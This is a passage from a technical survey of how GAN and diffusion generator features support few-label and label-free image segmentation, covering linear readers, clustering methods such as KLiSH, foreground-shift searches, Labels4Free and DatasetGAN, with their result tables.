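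Few-label segmentation no longer depends on GANs. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) uses a diffusion model to help train a segmentation model without labels. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled images, the segmentation model reaches 93.5% of the average recall of a reference model trained on 100,000.

Tritrong and colleagues also developed auto-shot segmentation, which needs no generator at test time. They generated 5,000 images, labelled them with the few-label reader, and trained a UNet on the pairs. The UNet learned from the reader's raw scores for every class, which preserved the reader's uncertainty about each pixel. It scored 84.5 on faces, compared with 82.1 when trained on the winning class alone. Random flips, rotations, shifts and changes of scale during training let it segment several faces of different sizes in one picture, which the generator cannot produce. DatasetGAN and its successors use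 the same idea on a larger scale to make synthetic datasets.

Cars and horses were harder. On photographs from PASCAL-Part, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, the auto-shot network trained from ten annotated cars averaged 52.2% IoU over six classes, against 58.7% for a fully supervised network. It did as well as the supervised network on car bodies and windows but much worse on licence plates (17.8% against 41.7%). On horses it averaged 53.1%, compared with 60.2% for a method that used more than 300 annotated images as well as marked body points. With a single annotated horse, the reader often labelled the rider as part of the animal.

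The one-label car results are more direct evidence of what the features contain than the higher scores on faces. After training on one annotated car seen from one angle, the segmenter found wheels, windows and license plates on generated cars seen from other angles. Wheels have no fixed place in these images, so position can't explain this result. The segmenter failed on some unusually large or small cars, and the one-label results are shown only as example images, without scores.

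### How large a reader, and which layers

A powerful reader might learn to segment parts itself instead of relying on what the features already encode, so Tritrong and colleagues varied the reader's size, using one annotated face and ten classes. A linear reader scored 74.0, a reader with one hidden layer scored 72.2, and a reader with two scored 74.1. All three take one pixel's vector at a time, so they allow the like-for-like comparison that Xu and Zheng's experiment lacked. Nonlinearity made little difference to the score, although the linear reader drew less accurate boundaries in complicated areas such as hair. A larger reader may also need more than one labelled image to use its capacity, so the result is weak evidence about what nonlinear readers could extract with thousands.

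Context helped more. Three convolutional readers with windows roughly 15, 31 and 60 positions wide scored 73.4, 75.2 and 77.9. The readers with wider windows also have more layers, so window size may not fully explain the improvement. A linear reader restricted to one pixel at a time still came within four points of the best.

Tritrong and colleagues then gave the largest reader only some of the feature maps, again with one annotated face:

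| Feature maps used | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|
| 4×4 and 8×8 | 59.6 |
| 16×16 and 32×32 | 79.1 |
| 64×64 to 512×512 | 69.0 |
| 4×4 to 32×32 | 75.2 |
| 16×16 to 512×512 | 75.0 |
| All | 77.9 |

The feature maps from the middle layers alone work at least as well as the full set. Adding the other maps doesn't help, possibly because each extra feature makes it easier to overfit the single training image. Copying the styles of these middle layers from one portrait to another also transfers smaller facial features. The result is consistent with Xu and Zheng's finding that class information is often richest near the middle layers.

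One position in a 32×32 map covers 32×32 pixels of a 1024×1024 portrait, about the size of an iris. Interpolating between neighbouring positions can locate a boundary more precisely than that, and thin parts have little effect on the weighted score anyway. The finer maps might have a greater advantage under a score that weighted all classes equally.

### Shapes with no name

The labels in all these experiments were ordinary parts, so the results fit the idea that a generator has something like an internal list of noses, mouths and wheels. Tritrong and colleagues tested that idea by drawing random shapes on a face, without following its features or any visible boundary. They trained the segmenter on these shapes as if they were parts, then applied it to other people's faces. It marked the corresponding regions across different head poses, and still worked when a region was stretched or out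 of view.

To transfer a shape that cuts across the cheek from one face to another, a generator's feature vectors must vary within the cheek, and vary in the same way on different people. If the features recorded only which part each pixel belonged to, every point on the cheek would have the same vector, and a classifier using one pixel at a time could not put one point inside the shape and its neighbour outside. Features that vary consistently in this way amount to a dense correspondence, which matches each point on one face with the same point on another, whether or not that point has a name.

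Mu, De Mello and colleagues (2022), in *CoordGAN*, give the idea a precise form. Every image has a map C that assigns each pixel a pair of coordinates in a frame shared by the whole category. The match for pixel (i, j) of the first image is the pixel of the second whose coordinates are closest:

$$T_{1,2}(i,j) = \arg\min_{p,q} \big\| C_1(i,j) - C_2(p,q) \big\|^2$$

If the tip of the nose on one face has coordinates (0.05, 0.10), the search finds the pixel on the other face with the nearest coordinates. "Nose" is just the annotator's name for one region of the frame, so any other region, such as a triangle across the cheek, can be copied in the same way.

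This makes "semantic segmentation" a misleading name for what a face generator's features encode. The features may be closer to coordinates, which the annotator's mask divides into parts. But named parts probably do differ from other regions. In Xu's measurements, nose pixels were far more similar to one another than to skin pixels, a sharper grouping than one would expect from smoothly changing coordinates. The features could well combine coordinates with part boundaries, varying gradually within a part and changing abruptly at its edge.

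Tritrong and colleagues showed the results of the arbitrary-shape test only in pictures, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. The test is difficult to score because nobody has marked where a meaningless shape on one face belongs on the next. A three-dimensional face model could provide these labels by mapping the shape from one head to another. One could then compare the IoU for shapes that follow parts with the IoU for shapes of the same size that cut across them. If the features encode named parts better than arbitrary regions, the IoU should be higher for the shapes that follow parts. A single-pixel reader would make the cleanest test, because a convolutional one could place a shape by its distance from the nearest eye or nostril. Position is again a possible shortcut on aligned portraits, although a fixed patch of the image would not stretch as the head turns.

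Endo and Kanamori provide some support from ordinary StyleGAN2 features. For annotations made of scribbles or a few marked points, they matched each annotated pixel to the three pixels with the most similar vectors in a new image. The matches were good enough to train their image-generating system, but they did not evaluate the matches directly. *GAN-Supervised Dense Visual Alignment* (2021) reports that a separate network trained only on GAN-generated images found dense correspondences about as well as the best supervised methods on several datasets. This result shows how consistent the generated images are, but it does not establish what the generator's inner layers encode.

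Mu and colleagues copied labels from one annotated photograph to others by correspondence alone, and reached an IoU of 52.3% on six facial classes, 23.8% on DatasetGAN's much finer face labels, and 13.2% on its car labels. However, they designed and trained their GAN to produce such correspondences, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary generator encodes them. The low score on cars also suggests a limit to relying on correspondence, since a car photographed from the front and one photographed from behind have few visible points in common. The problem is worse for bedrooms, because a lamp in one room has no particular counterpart in another. A linear probe that finds lamps in bedrooms must be using something that lamps share as a class, which is better described as semantic information.

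### What inversion loses

The features of a generated image are exactly those that produced it, but the features used for a photograph come from the generator's closest imitation of it. The mask fits that imitation. If the imitation's hairline is slightly too high, the mask's hairline will be too, however good the features are.

Saha, Cheng and Maji (2021), in *GANORCON*, measured how much inversion reduces accuracy by using DatasetGAN's classifier to segment photographs in two ways. The first method inverted each photograph and classified the resulting features. The second avoided inversion by training a separate network on generated images and their predicted masks, as in auto-shot segmentation. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, made a similar comparison with StyleGAN2. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

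| Study | Images | Classes | Inverted photographs | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Faces | 34 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| Saha and colleagues | Cars | 20 | 51.5 | 68.4 |
| Saha and colleagues | Cats | 16 | 15.9 | 30.8 |
| Baranchuk and colleagues | Faces | 34 | 51.7 | 57.0 |
| Baranchuk and colleagues | Bedrooms | 28 | 13.9 | 31.3 |
| Baranchuk and colleagues | Cats | 15 | 21.4 | 36.5 |
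| Baranchuk and colleagues | Horses | 21 | 17.7 | 45.4 |

Training a second network on predicted masks can improve results by itself, so inversion doesn't account for the whole gap. Saha and colleagues also tried this with features from a network that takes photographs directly and needs no inversion. The second network added 1.8 points on faces, 6.5 on cars and 1.5 on cats, compared with 10.6, 16.9 and 15.0 for StyleGAN. Inversion therefore probably accounts for most of the gap. Baranchuk and colleagues' gaps are harder to interpret because the training data also differed, with annotated photographs used for the inversion route and annotated generated images for the other.

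Running the search for longer doesn't solve the problem. On faces, Saha and colleagues got an mIoU of 41.8% after 1,000 steps, 43.0% after 10,000 and 42.8% after 20,000. When they shifted the test portraits to the left, StyleGAN reproduced them as centred heads turned to the right, because its training photographs contained turned heads but no off-centre ones.

A generator may also be unable to draw what the photograph shows. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, inverted the later layers of a Progressive GAN and could reconstruct its own images almost perfectly, so the remaining errors on real photographs had to come from the generator. In church scenes, the generator left out large human figures and fences. The features at those pixels describe whatever replaced the person, so no classifier can recover the person from them. For faces, *In-Domain GAN Inversion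 for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) lists lettering on a hat, earrings and strongly turned heads among its failures.

Searching in w+ gives a closer match. But *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), which describes the inversion method Baranchuk and colleagues used, argues that the code should also respond well to editing. Codes far from those the generator normally receives can reproduce a photograph and still edit badly. They may also segment badly, because the segmentation reader learned from ordinary features. According to *The Devil is in the Details* (2024), combining accuracy, editability and speed was still an open problem.

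Inversion lowers Tritrong and colleagues' face scores less than it lowers most others. When Saha and colleagues repeated the ten-label experiment with the single-pixel reader, they got a weighted IoU of 76.2 with inversion and 75.1 with a separate network. Inversion may still make details less accurate. In the original experiment, switching from inversion to the auto-shot UNet raised the IoU for ears from 27.0 to 37.3 and for hair from 79.2 to 84.0, even though the UNet was trained on the reader's masks.

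Galeev and colleagues found another way around inversion, which they call LayerMatch. They trained an encoder to take a generated image and predict the generator's activations directly, skipping the latent code. With φ_i for the true activations of layer i and a hat for the predicted ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i\|_2^2 + \|I_{gen} - I_{rec}\|_2^2$$

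To obtain I_rec, they replace the activations of one randomly chosen layer with the prediction and rerun the later layers, so the second term penalises errors that change the picture. The encoder then takes real photographs as input, and they fine-tune it on labelled ones.

With 1/512 of the CelebA-HQ labels, or about 60 portraits, LayerMatch reached an mIoU of 0.67. The same network with only ImageNet pretraining reached 0.62, and two methods that also used unlabelled photographs reached 0.62 and 0.63. About 70% of the gain over ImageNet pretraining comes from one class, eyeglasses, whose IoU rose from 0.01 to 0.68. The other 18 classes gained less than two points on average, and hats and necklaces stayed at zero. On churches, LayerMatch led only when at most 1/512 of the images had labels. Galeev and colleagues suggest that the church generator was worse than the face generator, or that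 errors in the church labels, which another network produced, distorted the comparison.

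## Clustering: segmentations found without labels

A classifier trained on even one annotated face learns which regions to find from the labels. Tritrong and colleagues' classifier also learned shapes that have no name, so success with labels is weak evidence that a generator's features distinguish noses better than arbitrary regions. Clustering groups pixels with similar feature vectors, without labels or any other information about parts or objects. If the groups still match noses and windows, their boundaries come from the features rather than an annotator.

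### Clusters in a single layer

In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) generated 200 images and took the feature vector at every position of one layer, after scaling each unit to mean zero and variance one. They pooled the vectors from all the images, with no record of where in the picture each came from, and ran spherical k-means on them. This algorithm starts with K directions, or centres, and assigns each vector to the centre closest to it in direction. It then moves each centre to the average direction of its members and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

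The clearest clusters came from a 32×32 layer of StyleGAN. On faces they matched eyes, nose and mouth, and on bedrooms they matched beds, pillows and windows. Because the images shared one set of clusters, the cluster for beds marked beds in different rooms and from different viewpoints.

The clustering relied on human judgment at several steps. Collins and colleagues tried various layers and values of K and kept the combination that looked most like a division into objects. They named each cluster after looking at five to ten images, and merged clusters that covered the same part. They published pictures of the clusters but no IoU scores.

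Pakhomov, Hira and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation in Style*, used ordinary k-means on StyleGAN2, usually with a 64×64 or 128×128 layer. They too found that earlier layers gave coarser but more meaningful regions. Ordinary k-means minimises the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

$$J = \sum_{n} \|x_n - \mu_{c(n)}\|^2$$

where c(n) is the cluster of vector n and μ is that cluster's centre. The sum runs over pixels, which puts small parts at a disadvantage. Suppose 100,000 hair pixels fall into two shades, each at distance 1 from the centre for hair. Giving each shade its own centre reduces J by 100,000. Suppose 500 pixels of glasses lie at distance 10 from the centre for skin. Giving the glasses their own centre reduces J by only about 50,000, so k-means splits the hair first, although the glasses are far more distinct.

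Hats, beards and glasses often failed to form clusters in these experiments. Pakhomov and colleagues addressed this with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They used it to find a change to the latent code that adds glasses to almost every portrait. Glasses then formed a cluster, but someone had to specify them first. CLIP also supplied the names of the clusters, so the captions it was trained on replace some of the manual annotation.

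A segmentation network trained on the clustered images reached an mIoU of 73.1% on real faces with eight classes. Pakhomov and colleagues list 70.0% for DatasetGAN, which used 16 annotated images. They also tested a finer set of face classes, leaving out earrings and necklaces because StyleGAN generates them poorly. On this set their network reached 62.5%, compared with 70.5% for a fully supervised one.

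### KLiSH: merging clusters by linear separability

K-means works best when each class gathers around one centre. In *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu measured how far GAN features depart from this pattern. Labelling StyleGAN2 face pixels by the nearest class centre gave an mIoU of 49.6%, while a trained linear probe reached 82.7%. They therefore built KLiSH (K-means with Linear Separability Heuristic), a clustering algorithm that looks for groups a linear boundary can separate.

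KLiSH relies on binary linear separability, which requires one linear function per class that separates the class from everything else:

$$W_k x + b_k > 1 \ \text{ if } x \text{ is in class } k, \qquad W_k x + b_k < -1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

This binary test is stricter than what the LSE needs. For example, if three classes lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, a classifier that compares the scores −x, 1 and x labels all three correctly. But the middle class fails the binary test, because no linear function is positive at 0 and negative at both −2 and 2.

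Xu, Zhang and Hu tested generators for this by training support vector machines (SVMs), a type of two-way linear classifier, on pseudo-labels. For StyleGAN2 faces, the SVMs reached 81.7%, one point below the LSE. The gap was larger for StyleGAN's bedrooms, where the SVMs scored 30.9% and the LSE 37.3%.

The algorithm itself uses no labels:

1. Generate 256 images, enlarge the feature maps from a few layers to 256×256, and stack them. This gives about 17 million vectors.
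2. Run k-means with far more clusters than there are likely to be parts, such as 100. Most of these small clusters lie inside a single part.
3. Train an SVM to separate each cluster from the rest, and compute the IoU between the pixels it selects and the cluster. Discard clusters with unusually low IoU, such as a strip around the ear that mixes ear, hair and face. Run k-means again from the remaining centres.
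4. Train the SVMs again. Take the cluster with the lowest IoU and merge it with the cluster most easily confused with it.
5. Repeat step 4 until one cluster is left, and keep the result of every stage.

To measure confusion between clusters, KLiSH rescales each SVM's scores so that −1 or less becomes 0 and 1 or more becomes 1. It then computes the cosine similarity between two clusters' rescaled scores. Suppose the rescaled scores on four pixels are (1, 0.5, 0, 0) for cluster p, (0.5, 1, 0, 0) for q and (0, 0, 1, 1) for r. The similarity is 0.8 between p and q and 0 between p and r, so p merges with q.

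KLiSH has no automatic stopping rule, so a person either looks through the stages and picks one or sets a minimum IoU. Xu, Zhang and Hu chose 26, 30 and 26 clusters for the three face generators. To score the clusters, they assigned each one to one of 15 pseudo-labelled classes, or to none, to maximise the mIoU. Several clusters could share a class. The table shows the resulting mIoU (%) beside that of the linear probe trained with labels. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges similar groups, and KASP is a fast approximation to spectral clustering, which can find groups of irregular shape.

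| Face generator | Clusters | K-means | KASP | Hierarchical | KLiSH | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 26 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| StyleGAN | 30 | 38.5 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| Progressive GAN | 26 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 69.3 |

KLiSH beats the other algorithms on all three generators, though the comparison has flaws. Each clustering score is the best of five trials. Hierarchical clustering used only 16 images at low resolution because it needs so much memory. The published k-means scores for 26 and 30 clusters are identical on every measure for both StyleGAN2 and Progressive GAN, possibly because of a copying error.

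A probe trained with labels on Progressive GAN's features reaches 69.3% on the 15 classes, but KLiSH, which clusters the features without labels, reaches only 29.0%. KLiSH instead finds other groupings that a linear boundary can separate about as well. Linear separability therefore doesn't distinguish the parts that people name from other groupings, at least in this generator. The named parts stand out much more in StyleGAN2.

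Xu, Zhang and Hu trained DeepLabV3 on 50,000 generated faces with KLiSH masks and tested it on real photographs from CelebAMask-HQ. It reached an mIoU of 47.2%, compared with 36.6% when trained on masks from hierarchical clustering. Training it on masks from an LSE gave 47.1% when the LSE had learned from one labelled image and 58.5% when it had learned from ten. KLiSH's clusters were thus about as useful as one labelled image, although matching them to class names took 100 labelled photographs. The network trained on KLiSH masks scored 76.0% on noses and 76.5% on hair, but zero on hats and earrings.

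### Foreground and background

Much of the work on label-free segmentation separates only the main object from its background. An alternative to clustering features is to change the latent code and see which pixels change colour in the same way.

Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, did this with BigBiGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet without its labels. They looked for a shift h of the latent code whose effect on every pixel p is close to one of two fixed colour changes:

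$$G(z+h)_p \approx A_{i(p)}\big(G(z)_p\big), \qquad i(p) \in \{1, 2\}$$

Each A multiplies the pixel's three colour values by a 3×3 matrix and adds three constants, so the two changes have only 24 parameters in total, shared across all images. The value of i(p) at each pixel then divides the image into two regions.

Voynov and colleagues took 120 candidate shifts from an earlier method, fitted the two colour changes for each, and measured the remaining error. They kept the 70% of shifts with the lowest error. A shift that relights the whole picture also has a low error, but it doesn't separate regions because its two colour changes are nearly the same. They therefore picked the shift whose two colour changes differed most. This shift lightens one region and darkens the other, and the pixels that become brighter form the mask. Finally, they discarded poor examples and trained a UNet on the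 generated images and masks.

*Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) searches directly, without a list of candidates, for a shift that leaves the edges in the image unchanged while making the centre brighter relative to the border. A second search finds a shift with the opposite effect on brightness. The mask consists of the pixels that are brighter after the first shift than after the second. As before, a UNet learns from the results.

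Both teams tested on photographs of birds (CUB) and flowers, and on three collections of varied scenes with a marked main object. The table gives IoU in per cent. Its first row lists the best earlier results from Voynov and colleagues' comparisons. Those for birds and flowers come from other GAN methods, and the rest come from hand-designed rules.

| Method | Birds | Flowers | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
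|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 55.5 | 76.4 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 43.3 |
| Voynov and colleagues | 71.0 | 80.4 | 68.4 | 51.1 | 46.4 |
| Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues | 66.4 | 54.1 | 71.3 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

For birds and flowers, Voynov and colleagues used BigBiGAN's encoder to generate images resembling the training photographs, while Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues used the same segmenter for every dataset. The flower scores are weak evidence anyway, because an automatic method produced the reference masks and left some empty.

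These were leading results for their time. Diffuse2Seg, the 2026 system mentioned earlier, was fine-tuned on labelled images before testing, so its score is not comparable to these.

Voynov and colleagues also tested whether their masks were limiting the UNet's accuracy. They kept the generated images but replaced the masks with those of a supervised network. The IoU fell by a point on ECSSD and rose by 1.4 points on DUTS, but it rose by 9.5 points on DUT-OMRON. Masks from the latent shift therefore trained the UNet about as well as the supervised masks on ECSSD and DUTS. However, the IoU between the two sets of masks was only 41%. Voynov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the generated images, which would make a network trained on clean photographs less accurate.

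### How general the foreground shift is

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues ran their search on twelve generators with the same settings. With one shift instead of two, the IoU on birds ranged from 15.9% for ContraGAN to 60.1% for BigBiGAN, and ContraGAN scored 7.5% on DUT-OMRON. The phrase "each of your deep generative models" in the paper's title therefore overstates the result, since some of the masks are close to useless.

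They also report that generators that make more realistic images produced more accurate segmenters, and suggest that separating foreground from background is important for generating images. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because most pixels are background and a nearly empty mask labels those correctly. ContraGAN's segmenter labels 85.8% of DUT-OMRON's pixels correctly, but its IoU is 7.5%. A correlation between image realism and IoU would be more convincing.

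Ten runs of the search from different starting points found almost the same shift, with an average cosine similarity of 0.987. Changing the settings had a large effect, although Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues describe the method as only modestly sensitive to them. Halving the weight on brightness lowered the IoU on birds from 65.8% to 41.8%, and doubling the size of the shift lowered it from 60.1% to 43.5%.

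### Training a mask by pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Labels4Free*, trained a small network to read a mask from StyleGAN2's features. It resembles the probes of the earlier sections, but its training signal comes from a discriminator instead of labels. The network produces a mask M, which cuts the object out of one generated image and pastes it onto a background from another:

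$$I = M \odot G(w) + (1 - M) \odot G_{bg}(w')$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The discriminator compares these composites with real photographs. If the mask cuts off half a horse, the composite looks wrong, and the discriminator's gradient pushes the mask network to correct it. The generator stays frozen. To obtain backgrounds without objects, Abdal and colleagues set all the units in an early layer of a copy of the generator to zero, which removes the object and leaves a rough background.

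The mask network processes one pixel's features at a time but has nonlinear layers, so it is a weaker test of accessibility than the LSE.

On generated faces, the masks reached an mIoU of 90% against pseudo-labels when the latent codes stayed near the average, where images are cleanest, and 82% when they didn't. The scores were 89% on cars, 81% on cats and 75% on horses. On real faces, inverting the photographs and reading the mask gave 88%, the same as a supervised network. These scores are averages over two classes, while KLiSH's are averages over 15.

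An earlier method, *Emergence of Object Segmentation in Perturbed Generative Models* (2019), similarly relies on the fact that a correctly cut-out object can shift against its background and still look real. It requires training a new GAN that draws the object and background as separate layers. When Abdal and colleagues trained it on faces, it reached 67% and produced much worse images. Their own result is better evidence about ordinary generators, because StyleGAN2 was trained without separate layers or masks.

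Two further tests in Abdal and colleagues' supplement are less informative than they seem because training probably collapsed to an empty mask in both. One test used features from only the last layer, and the other used backgrounds from an unrelated photograph collection. In each, the mIoU on faces fell to 34%, with about 69% of the pixels correct. A mask that marks everything as background would get almost exactly these scores, since its IoU would be 69% for background and zero for the face. Abdal and colleagues take the first result as evidence that several layers are necessary, but the last layer may still contain a usable segmentation that this training method failed to find.

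The method also needs separate settings for each category, such as training length, which is 1,000 steps for faces and 250 for cars. It also depends on foreground and background being independent, so a bed in a bedroom would be a hard case. *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images* gives this dependence as the main limit on where such methods apply.

### Human choices, colour and position

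All of these methods involve some human judgement, which can contribute more to the result when there are more choices to make. Matching KLiSH's clusters to named classes takes 26 decisions for StyleGAN2, one per cluster, whereas the LSE has 83,520 weights to fit. The matching can group clusters but can't divide one, so it couldn't correct a cluster that crossed the edge of the nose. The 76.0% score on noses in real photographs must therefore come mostly from the clusters.

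Choosing the number of clusters is a bigger problem, because too few merge parts and too many split them. If the number is chosen to make the clusters match human-defined parts, a match shows that the features contain that division, but they may contain many others.

Clusters might also follow colour. Feng, Gadde and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Network-free, unsupervised semantic segmentation with synthetic images*, because their method uses only the output's colours. They keep one image's latent code in StyleGAN2's early layers and use codes from 50 other images in the later layers, which changes the colours but not the layout. Each pixel then has 150 colour values, and k-means groups the pixels whose colours change together.

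On generated faces, this separated the person from the background with an mIoU of 80%. Feng and colleagues got 88% when they retrained Labels4Free and 83% with Pakhomov and colleagues' method. Later layers thus recolour the picture region by region, and a method can recover much of the foreground without reading any features. Clusters of features could therefore partly reflect which pixels share a colour scheme. When Feng and colleagues used red, green and blue values, some clusters followed shiny highlights, which change with the lighting, not the object. Using the LAB colour scale instead reduced the problem.

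With the best settings, the mIoU on 500 faces was 74% with two clusters, 79% with four and 69% with ten. The foreground clusters were chosen by position, on the assumption that the object is near the centre.

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues make the same assumption when they search for a shift that brightens the centre. To check how much it matters, they searched instead for any shift that makes brightness vary strongly across the image. The IoU was 53.5% on birds and 41.6% on DUTS, lower than with the centre rule but far from zero, so the foreground is not just an artefact of looking in the middle. Their segmenters sometimes mark something other than what an annotator would call the object. On birds they often include branches and feeders, and on StyleGAN2 portraits they select the face and hair but leave out the clothes.

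Position is harder to rule out as an explanation for clusters of features. Collins and colleagues gave k-means no coordinates, but the features contain them, so position could explain the clusters on aligned faces, as it could the results of probes. This objection applies much less to the clusters on bedrooms. The obvious control would be to cluster pixels by colour and coordinates alone, using the same number of clusters and matching them to names in the same way. Collins and colleagues, Pakhomov and colleagues, and Xu, Zhang and Hu do not report this control.

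## Label synthesis: DatasetGAN and its successors

Several of the experiments described so far end by training an ordinary segmentation network on generated images whose pixels have been labeled by some method. Tritrong and colleagues did this to avoid inversion, but for Zhang and colleagues it was the whole purpose of DatasetGAN. They attached a label predictor to a generator, so that every sampled image came with a mask. This label synthesis also tests the generator's features indirectly, because a network trained only on synthetic masks will segment real photographs badly if the masks are mostly wrong.

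### From sixteen annotated faces to ten thousand

An experienced annotator outlined every recognisable part in a small set of StyleGAN images: 16 faces, 16 cars, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms. Each face had 58 outlined regions on average and took about 19 minutes to annotate, whereas outlining only the head took 74 seconds. The 16 faces took about five hours in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that annotating 10,000 images in the same detail would take more than 3,200 hours.

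The rest is automatic:

1. Ten classifiers, each a three-layer neural network, learn to predict a part label from one pixel's 5,056-number feature vector. They train on random samples of pixels that include at least one from every labelled region, so small parts are not left out. The generator stays frozen.
2. The generator produces new images, and the ten classifiers vote on the label of every pixel.
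3. A filter discards the 10% of images on which the classifiers disagree most.
4. DeepLabV3 trains on the remaining images and masks. It then segments real photographs directly, without the generator.

The standard dataset has 10,000 images. Generating and labelling one takes about nine seconds, so the whole set takes roughly a day.

The filter measures disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If classifier i gives the probabilities P_i for a pixel's possible labels, and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), then

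$$D = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

Suppose five classifiers give a pixel probability 1 of being nose and five give it probability 1 of being cheek. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69, and each classifier's entropy is zero, so D is 0.69. If all ten classifiers give nose and cheek equal probability, D is zero. The filter therefore catches pixels on which the classifiers learned different rules from the few training images, but misses those on which they all give the same split probabilities or make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues summed D over each image and found that the total identified failed images better than the score from StyleGAN's discriminator.

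### Scores on real photographs

Zhang and colleagues compared DatasetGAN with two other ways of using the same annotated images. The transfer-learning baseline starts from weights trained to segment MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusts only the last layer. The semi-supervised baseline also learns from the unlabelled photographs used to train StyleGAN. All three use the same segmentation network. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

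| Test photographs | Classes | Annotated images | Transfer learning | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ADE20K) | 12 | 16 | 24.85 | 28.68 | 45.64 |
| Cars (ADE20K) | 5 | 16 | 44.92 | 45.07 | 57.77 |
| Cars | 20 | 16 | 33.91 | 44.51 | 62.33 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 8 | 16 | 62.83 | 63.36 | 70.01 |
| Faces | 34 | 16 | 45.77 | 48.17 | 53.46 |
| Birds | 11 | 30 | 21.33 | 25.04 | 36.76 |
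| Cats | 16 | 30 | 21.58 | 24.85 | 31.26 |
| Bedrooms | 19 | 40 | 22.52 | 30.15 | 36.83 |

The semi-supervised comparison is more informative because that baseline has access to the same photographs and labels as DatasetGAN. DatasetGAN's advantage is largest on cars and birds, which vary a lot in position and viewpoint, so this advantage doesn't depend on the fixed layout of aligned portraits. However, the five tests without a named dataset have only 20 photographs each.

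The baselines might have been at a disadvantage because they learned from generated images and were tested on photographs. On ADE20K cars, Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained them on 16 labelled photographs from the same collection as the test set. The semi-supervised baseline's score rose to 34.82% on 12 classes but stayed well below DatasetGAN's 45.64%.

They also trained DeepLabV3 on 2,600 labelled car photographs from ADE20K and compared it with DatasetGAN trained on 25 annotated images. On a coarse task with five classes, the supervised network scored slightly higher on ADE20K (59.41% against 57.71%), while DatasetGAN scored slightly higher on cars from PASCAL, which neither was trained on (55.65% against 54.31%). DatasetGAN scored about the same on ADE20K with only 16 annotated images (57.77%).

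The same method can locate keypoints, which are named points on an object. The classifiers predict a heat value for each pixel, highest at the keypoint and lower further away. At the loosest error threshold, the final network placed 79.9% of car keypoints correctly, compared with 43.5% for transfer learning. This result, like Tritrong and colleagues' test with arbitrary shapes, suggests that the features vary within a part, although the final network may also have corrected errors in the heat maps.

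### Which images, and how many

With one annotated image, DatasetGAN scored 33.92% on the 12-class car task, beating both main baselines. Its score rose to 41.19% with seven images, 43.61% with 13 and 46.74% with 19. The one-image score is close to the semi-supervised method's score with 16 labelled photographs.

An expert chose these images to be representative and varied. Random selection gave 40.06% with seven images (standard deviation 1.32 points over five draws) and 44.41% with 19. Active learning, which used the classifiers' disagreement to shortlist images for the expert, reached 46.82% with 19 images, about the same as the expert alone.

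The number of synthetic images mattered less. Increasing it from 3,000 to 20,000 raised the score from 43.34% to 45.04%. With 10,000 images, using the filter to discard 10% of them raised the score from 44.60% to 45.64%, and discarding 20% raised it to 45.18%. The larger gain, about one point, is smaller than the variation between random choices of seven annotated images, although Zhang and colleagues describe filtering as important.

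Most errors involved thin parts, such as facial wrinkles, cat whiskers and bird legs, or parts without a visible boundary, such as a cat's neck. StyleGAN generated blurred bird legs or left them out, so the annotator could hardly label them and the synthetic dataset contained almost none. Nothing in an image marks where a neck ends, so the annotator has to choose a boundary, and the classifiers have to learn that choice from 30 examples.

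### How much the classifier features contribute

DatasetGAN's classifiers are nonlinear, so its success doesn't by itself show that the generator encodes parts linearly. A linear classifier might do nearly as well, as one did for Tritrong and colleagues, but we can't tell from the scores in the table.

DeepLabV3, the final network, starts from weights trained on ImageNet, so it has features learned from human labels before it is trained on synthetic masks. The semi-supervised baseline uses the same weights, so they can't explain DatasetGAN's lead over it. But they do contribute to the score itself, so 53.46% on faces is not a measure of what StyleGAN's features contain.

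*BigDatasetGAN* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this contribution can be. Li and colleagues extended the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using BigGAN, a generator that takes the class as an input. One annotator labelled about five generated images per class, and could recognise at least some of the samples in all but three classes. The label predictor then produced masks for 100,000 new images. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on these images and masks on some 8,000 hand-labelled photographs. The table gives mIoU in per cent, and the last column is the average over seven tasks.

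| Starting weights | Training images | Object or background | 16 classes | 992 classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Hand-labelled only | 44.7 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet, with labels | Hand-labelled only | 66.3 | 58.7 | 17.8 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 100,000 synthetic | 67.5 | 64.6 | 22.8 | 59.0 |
| ImageNet, without labels | Hand-labelled only | 67.4 | 54.0 | 17.4 | 52.5 |
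| ImageNet, without labels | 100,000 synthetic | 71.1 | 64.8 | 30.8 | 60.5 |

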